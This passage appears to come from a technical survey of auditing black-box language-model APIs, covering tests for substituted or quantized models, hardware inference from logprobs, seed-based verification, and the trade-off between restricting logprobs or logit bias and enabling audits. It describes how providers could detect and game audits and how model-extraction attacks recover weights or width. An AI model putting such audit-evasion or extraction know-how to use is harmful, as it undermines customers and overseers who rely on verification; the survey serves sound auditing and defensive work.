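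A test of this kind can flag an honest provider for trivial reasons. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MMD test flagged a Mistral endpoint at Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space cut the share of trials flagged to 21%.

Their own test uses the reference model's probabilities as well as its text. For each prompt, the verifier takes one response from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model, then scores each response by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens its tokens are. If the API runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. If the API's scores fall near one end too often across prompts, or bunch in the middle, the models differ. The test takes most of its responses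 from the local copy because they cost less than API calls.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on providers that replace some or all of their responses. The table gives each test's power, averaged over every replacement rate from 0 to 100%, with 100 API calls per trial. Random guessing would score 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Replacement | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
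| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests are therefore nearly useless for detecting 8-bit weights at this budget. They are much better at detecting a hidden prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training. The rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 in all six of these cases.

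Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same weakness in other methods. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from text by their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on unrelated models. Exam scores were no better at separating the versions, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name doesn't reveal its precision, and a system prompt can make it give the wrong name.

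These failures matter less to a customer who only cares about answer quality, since a version that no test can distinguish from the original is probably almost as good. But 8-bit weights are cheaper to serve, so the customer may still be paying for the original model without getting it.

### Inferring precision and hardware

Logprobs reveal far more than text about how a provider runs a model. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025), a verifier runs a known model on several GPUs and software setups and collects the logprobs. Different setups add numbers in a different order or use different approximations, which leaves patterns in the logprobs' last digits. The verifier splits each 32-bit logprob into its sign, exponent and mantissa, then trains a classifier to recognize the setup. The prompts ask for random words because the top tokens then have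 similar logprobs.

For three models, the classifier distinguished 16-bit weights from 8-bit and 4-bit ones with over 99.5% accuracy, a task on which the text-based tests had struggled. In a harder experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly identified which of 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention code was in use 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. All the errors were on FP16 combinations, with none on BF16. On SGLang, a program companies use to serve models, accuracy was 99.1% over 16 combinations.

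These results depend on having a copy of the same model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others, it identified the number format in only 23% to 60% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This makes the method unreliable for closed models.

A busy service would also be harder to classify than a test server, because the last digits depend on the batch size, which varies with demand. The verifier needs training data for each common batch size. Some GPUs can't be told apart at all, such as the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti, which always gave the same results in tests with image classifiers because their designs are similar. A match is therefore evidence for a group of setups rather than for one GPU.

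Zhang and colleagues also tried to construct inputs on which two setups would choose different answers. This worked for image classifiers, where a program can adjust each pixel slightly, but was unstable for language models because prompts consist of whole tokens and can't be changed in small steps. B3IT avoids this problem by testing random prompts instead.

### Re-running a response with the same seed

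If a verifier has the model's weights, the most direct check is to repeat the provider's calculation. Comparing whole texts doesn't work, however, because if noise alters one token, everything after it changes too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature 0, and none of the responses exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) solves this by feeding the provider's text into the reference model. Both models then have the same preceding words at every position, so an early difference doesn't affect later positions. This is also several times faster than generating new text, because the reference model can process all the positions at once.

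The remaining problem is that tokens are drawn at random. Many servers draw a token by adding a separate random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. When these numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with its softmax probability. The numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them.

In the six-token model at T = 1, suppose the seed gives A the random number 0.30 and B 1.32. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 2.30 and 2.32, so the provider returns B. Noise in the verifier's own run might raise A's logit to 2.03. B would then lose to A by 0.01, and the verifier would record that margin as the score. If the provider had instead returned F, with a random number of 0.5, F's total would be −2.5 and the score would be 4.83, far more than noise could explain.

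With the same seed, the provider and verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The scores also reveal a wrong seed or temperature, which a check of the weights alone would miss.

Differences in hardware make the check less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues treated two types of GPU as equally legitimate, the check needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect 4-bit weights and other large errors in Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0.

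A second version of the method needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the provider has to send a compressed copy of the model's hidden states with each response. These show that the right model processed the text but not that it wrote it, because a dishonest provider could write the text with a cheap model, run it through the expensive one and send the correct hidden states. The same problem affects schemes in which the provider sends logprobs as proof. However, running the text through the expensive model also costs money, so this trick would save less than serving only the cheap model.

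Customers can already run the seed-based check on open models if the API accepts a temperature of 0, because there is then no random draw to reproduce. For closed models, the developer or a trusted third party would have to run the check.

### Providers that recognize an audit

All of these tests rely on the provider treating audit requests like any others. A dishonest provider could look for requests that resemble audits and send only those to the genuine model. It could easily spot an account that sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token, sends thousands of one-token prompts at temperature 0, or repeats the same 25 prompts ten times each.

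Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider could also hide an update by storing the old model's logprobs for very short prompts and returning those. The verifier could respond by switching to longer prompts, which cost more, because storing logprobs for every possible prompt would take too much memory. They argue that such tricks, if discovered, would damage a provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates would, but this deters only providers that expect to be caught.

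A better defence is to make the audit look like normal use. The rank test sends each prompt once and takes its prompts from real conversations, so a provider has little to recognize. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows how it works and serves the genuine model only for prompts likely to reveal the substitution. Re-running responses at a known seed offers stronger protection, because the verifier can choose which responses to check after the provider has sent them. The provider then has to serve every request correctly or risk having a bad response checked.

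A provider can also replace a random share of all responses, which doesn't require recognizing audits and makes every comparison of averages harder. If only 20% of requests go to the model that gives a token a probability of 0.31, the average probability is 0.302, and its gap from the original model's 0.30 is five times smaller. A user who sees only text would need 25 times as many draws, or about 830,000 from each side. In an experiment with 8-bit versions of larger Llama models, Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when 20% of responses were replaced.

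Logprobs are more reliable for detecting a model that is substituted on only some requests, because each response comes from one model or the other. If the two models' logprobs differ by much more than the noise, the substitution can be detected from a single substituted response. At a replacement rate of 20%, 20 requests have a 99% chance of including at least one.

Text-only tests may also improve if they look for individual unusual responses instead of a shift in the average. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on the fact that a different model tends to write some responses that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. On 26 honest endpoints with varying setups, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of responses were replaced, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The replacements came from different models, not quantized copies of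 the claimed one, so the result doesn't show that the test can detect 8-bit weights.

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that certifies which code and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 3 8B on one GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to return the first token. Customers have to trust the maker of the chip instead of the provider, and they need a way to check that the certified weights are the ones the provider advertised.

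## Restricting outputs as a defence, and what it costs auditors

The cheapest extraction attacks and the cheapest audits both need logprobs, so a provider that withholds logprobs to protect its model also makes the model harder to check. Companies faced a similar choice with earlier machine-learning services, and researchers tested how much protection coarser outputs gave those services.

### Lessons from classifiers

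A classifier sorts an input into one of several categories, and its API may report a confidence score for each. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the score p for "yes" satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's describe the input and the w's and b are the secret weights. Each query gives one equation, so n + 1 well-chosen queries reveal every weight.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and tested rounding as a defence. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals made little difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, which still did much better than attacks that saw only the chosen category.

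An API that returns only a category still reveals information about the model. If an attacker changes an input in small steps until the answer flips from yes to no, p is 0.5 at that point and the right-hand side of the equation is 0. Enough such points determine the weights up to a common scale. Binary search with a logit bias also works by finding the point where the answer changes.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) studies a different leak, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. Rounding the scores or returning only the top k didn't stop the attack. It partly worked even when the API returned only the top category, because models make different mistakes on data they have trained on. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr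 and colleagues (2021) altered each input slightly and checked whether the category changed. It tended to change less often for training data, and this attack did about as well as attacks that used scores.

Coarser outputs usually raise the number of queries an attack needs without making recovery impossible. But many of these attacks rely on changing the input in small steps, which Carlini and colleagues point out is impractical with language models because their inputs are whole tokens. Attackers could make small changes to the logit bias instead. This helps explain why a provider gains more by restricting logit bias than by rounding logprobs.

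### How language-model APIs narrowed

OpenAI's API once had an "echo" option that returned the prompt along with the generated text. Combined with logprobs, it listed likely next tokens at every position in the prompt, so a 1,000-token query returned about 1,000 lists. In 2023 OpenAI stopped users from combining the two options, though it still allowed each one alone. The change also removed an easy way for users to measure the probability a model assigns to their own text.

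OpenAI and Google further restricted their APIs in response to the 2024 attacks. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it reports.

Logprobs then became scarce on reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since o1-preview. Users in the thread also got no logprobs from gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason.

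Some logprob access returned with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026, a user reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned logprobs with the reasoning effort set to "none", but the list was empty when the user also turned on Structured Outputs, which forces answers into a fixed format. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got server errors from GPT-5.2 for a request that still worked on GPT-5.1. These failures look more like software faults than a deliberate defence.

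If logprobs still require a reasoning effort of "none", some newer models can't return them at all. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as supporting that setting, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google's models show a similar pattern. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither model returned logprobs through either of Google's APIs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Access to logprobs can also depend on which API is used. *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible service rejected a request for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Zhang and colleagues collected 20 per prompt from the same model.

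Companies that host open-weight models often return more detail. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* offers the chosen token's logprob and up to 20 alternatives. FP16 can exactly represent four values in its sample response, including −0.39575195 and −2.65625, so the server probably rounded the logprobs themselves to 16 bits. This rounding gives steps of 0.002 near −3, much smaller than typical run-to-run noise.

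The table gives the most recent evidence for each service. User reports cover particular requests, and providers can change what they return at any time.

| Service or model | Logprobs returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 models | Up to 20 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Some with reasoning off, but unreliable | User reports, early 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | User report, 2026 |
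| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | None | User report, 2026 |
| Anthropic, newest models | None | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
| xAI, all models on OpenRouter | 8 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek's own service, V3.1 | Yes | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Azure and Fireworks | 5 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepInfra, open-weight models | Chosen token and up to 20 alternatives | DeepInfra's documentation |

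Other hosts on OpenRouter that supported logprobs returned 20, including for open-weight models from Mistral, Meta and Qwen.

This patchwork explains why three papers describe API access so differently. In their ellipse paper, Finlayson and colleagues call OpenAI the only major commercial provider that still gives access to logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found logprobs at 23% of the endpoints they reached. In the NightVision paper, Ellis and colleagues say that most commercial providers now reveal only the chosen token's logprob and don't allow logit bias.

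The 23% figure counts endpoints, many of them run by small hosts serving open-weight models, so logprobs could still be rare among the large closed providers. Even so, the ellipse paper's claim is too narrow, because xAI was returning eight logprobs per step in 2025. NightVision's description is better read as the attack's minimum requirements than as a survey of APIs, since several services return more than the chosen token's logprob and many of the newest closed models return no logprobs.

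### Restricting logit bias

Removing logit bias altogether would stop every method that uses it to raise chosen tokens into the returned results. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. NightVision has since estimated the width of some models without logit bias, but far less efficiently and with large errors. Developers could no longer use logit bias to block unwanted words, keep answers within a format or imitate the effect of fine-tuning, and auditors would lose the one-query calibration test.

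Other settings can still leak information, including temperature and top-k sampling, which Carlini and colleagues mention. In the six-token model, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes token F appear in 3.4% of draws instead of 0.4%. A user can count A and F at this temperature and double the logarithm of the ratio of the counts to estimate the gap between their logits. This is still slow for rare tokens in a real vocabulary.

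A milder option is to replace logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model may not produce. Carlini and colleagues say this would still prevent their attack, but that depends on when the server computes the logprobs. If it computes them after removing the blocked token, the top token's logprob rises from y to y′, and the blocked token's probability is

p = 1 − e^(y − y′).

Blocking E in the six-token model raises A's logprob from −0.45619 to −0.44452, which gives E's correct probability, 0.0116. This works almost the same way as the attack with a bias of −1, but the rise is about 1.6 times larger. A block-list is therefore much safer if the server computes logprobs before applying it, or doesn't return logprobs for requests that use it.

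Providers could also allow logit bias and logprobs separately but not in the same request, as OpenAI did with echo. Few ordinary users would need both together. Carlini and colleagues say their attack is ten times cheaper with both, so this rule might raise the cost of finding GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's width from $200 to about $2,000. That would deter a curious customer more than a competitor. The higher cost also applies mainly to the first attacker. Finlayson and colleagues point out that once someone publishes a model's subspace, others need only about d values to reconstruct each new output.

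Rate limits restrict how many logits a user can read for one prompt. To hide a width of 4,096 from someone who reads five logits per query, a provider could allow at most 819 biased queries per prompt. It would have to choose this limit independently of the model's real width, or the limit would reveal the width. It would also have to record everyone's queries and combine them across accounts, because an attacker could open several. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a record is a privacy risk.

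Instead of setting fixed limits, a provider could look for suspicious patterns of queries. Attackers have often found ways around similar detectors for older kinds of models. A detector could also flag auditors by mistake, because their queries are often repetitive, like those of attackers.

### Adding noise or disguising the model

Noise can hide small differences between logits, but it has to be the same each time a user repeats a prompt, or the user can average it away. Carlini and colleagues therefore simulated noise that stays fixed for each prompt. They added different amounts to logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage, and plotted the resulting error in the recovered last layer. Their curve shows how noise affects the accuracy of the recovered weights, but not whether it hides the model's width.

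Hiding the width would take a lot of noise. Suppose a provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logit, enough to make many reported probabilities about 1.6 times too high or too low. By the same calculation as for rounding errors, the noise in a table of 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens has a largest singular value of about

0.5 × (√5,000 + √5,000) = 71.

It would hide only directions that change a typical logit by less than 71/5,000 = 0.014. Most of the model's dimensions would probably still be detectable, while anyone using the logprobs as confidence scores would get poor scores. This fits Khilar's toy model, where noise never hid the width.

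Fixed noise would affect some audits more than others. A change detector could still work, because the noise would be the same before and after an update. But a user who compared the service's outputs with those of the public weights would see differences even if the provider were serving the right model.

A provider can instead make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues add columns to W, perpendicular to the real ones, and extend each hidden state with random numbers. The added columns are small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions but large enough to look like real dimensions. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of its actual 768.

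An attacker could defeat this disguise by averaging repeated responses if the server drew new random numbers for every request. Averaging 100 responses to each prompt would shrink the fake dimensions tenfold and leave the real ones unchanged. The server could prevent this by computing the random numbers from the prompt and a secret key. The disguise protects only the width, but it has very little effect on ordinary users.

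The most thorough defence is to remove the bottleneck. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the parts that handles more than v numbers. For v = 100,000, the second part would need over 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary last layer with d = 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs without the bottleneck, such as models that write one byte at a time. These have only about 256 possible outputs, fewer than d, so their logits can fill the whole output space. But a provider would have to train a new model, and auditors could no longer use its linear signature.

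### What text alone gives away

None of these defences stops a competitor from training a model on the text an API returns, a practice known as distillation. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction attacks add much to the danger distillation already poses.

Training on a model's text can transfer a lot of skill without access to its logprobs, as two projects show. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on a Gemini model's answers to 1,000 questions, including its written reasoning. The open model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%. DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) similarly trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model.

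The two projects did have access to the teacher's reasoning, which many closed providers now hide or summarize. Hiding the reasoning may protect a provider from this kind of copying more than hiding logprobs does.

Logprobs matter more to someone who wants a student model to match the teacher's probabilities. But Anshumann and colleagues showed in distillation experiments that a top-20 list is a poor substitute for the full distribution. So withholding one mostly protects other things, such as the model's width, the number format and part of the information about hidden prompts.

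### The case for secrecy and the case for access

Providers have reasons to keep even these details private. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Knowing the width helps a rival estimate how large a model is and what it costs to run. Even if a stolen last layer does no immediate harm, a provider can't know which details a future attack could use, and it can't take back weights once they are extracted.

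Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits of access outweigh these harms. They say that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor build a better one, while customers who can detect updates have more reason to trust the provider. Their argument is stronger for the width than for full outputs. They acknowledge that their methods make distillation and prompt recovery cheaper, but consider both already known threats.

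How much auditors lose depends on what they want to check. B3IT can detect changes without logprobs and still costs very little to run. It needs a temperature close to 0, so a provider that fixed the temperature at 1 would block B3IT too. Auditors lose much more when checking number formats, because text-based tests can barely detect 8-bit weights.

Small differences in cost can determine whether anyone runs an audit. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five language models on a set of benchmarks four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

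A provider would also want outsiders to notice some changes. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor on xAI's developer API might have missed these changes because they affected the version on X, but the same kind of mistake could happen to an API.

The case for keeping logprobs secret is weak for open-weight models, because anyone can already download the weights. Logprobs can also reveal whether the host has quantized or replaced the model, which customers would want to know. Chauvin and colleagues hope that customers will push hosts to support logprobs.

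### Ways to give auditors access

One compromise is to give logprobs only to accredited auditors, but a dishonest provider would then know which accounts belong to auditors and could serve the genuine model only to those accounts.

To avoid this, the provider could store logprobs for everyone's responses and let the auditor choose later which ones to inspect. Storing 20 token IDs and their logprobs, at four bytes per value, takes 160 bytes per generated token, or 160 gigabytes per billion tokens. A cheating provider could still fake the logprobs, but only by running the genuine model as well. Customers would also have to agree to let an auditor see their conversations.

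A provider could also return logprobs to anyone for a short public list of prompts, with one token of output each, because a change detector needs only one prompt while finding the width takes more than d prompts. If a third party chose 50 new prompts every month, an attacker would need almost seven years to collect 4,096. But the provider would know the prompts and could keep returning the old model's answers to them. Choosing new prompts each month makes this harder, but each new prompt needs a fresh reference.

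Providers could also track logprobs themselves, which Chauvin and colleagues recommend for catching accidental changes. This would be useful even if providers never published the results, but customers would have to trust any results they did publish.

The ellipse signature would let a trusted third party check disputed outputs using only the model's last layer. For d = 4,096 and v = 100,000, that layer has about 410 million numbers, or 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The third party would have to keep it secret, because providers changed their APIs to protect this layer and a leak would undo much of the benefit of those changes.

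Attested hardware, such as the trusted execution environment that Cai and colleagues tested, keeps the weights with the provider. They measured only a small slowdown, so it has the least overhead of the strong guarantees, at least for a small model on one GPU. However, it depends on trusting the chip maker.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that dependence. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that a response came from them. Finlayson and colleagues note that one such system, zkLLM, gives much stronger guarantees than their ellipse signature but makes running the model take far more computation. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a zkLLM proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes several minutes and is about 200 kilobytes. Another system, TOPLOC,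 reduces the overhead by compressing the evidence into short codes that tolerate small numerical differences, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

Proofs that take several minutes each are too slow to run on every response but may be acceptable for spot checks. If a provider replaced 10% of its responses, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one replacement. At five minutes each, the proofs would take about two and a half hours. The auditor would have to choose the responses after the provider had sent them, and the provider would need to reproduce its calculations exactly. Ordinary servers can't do that because their results vary slightly from run to run, and the code that Thinking Machines published to remove this variation slows them down.
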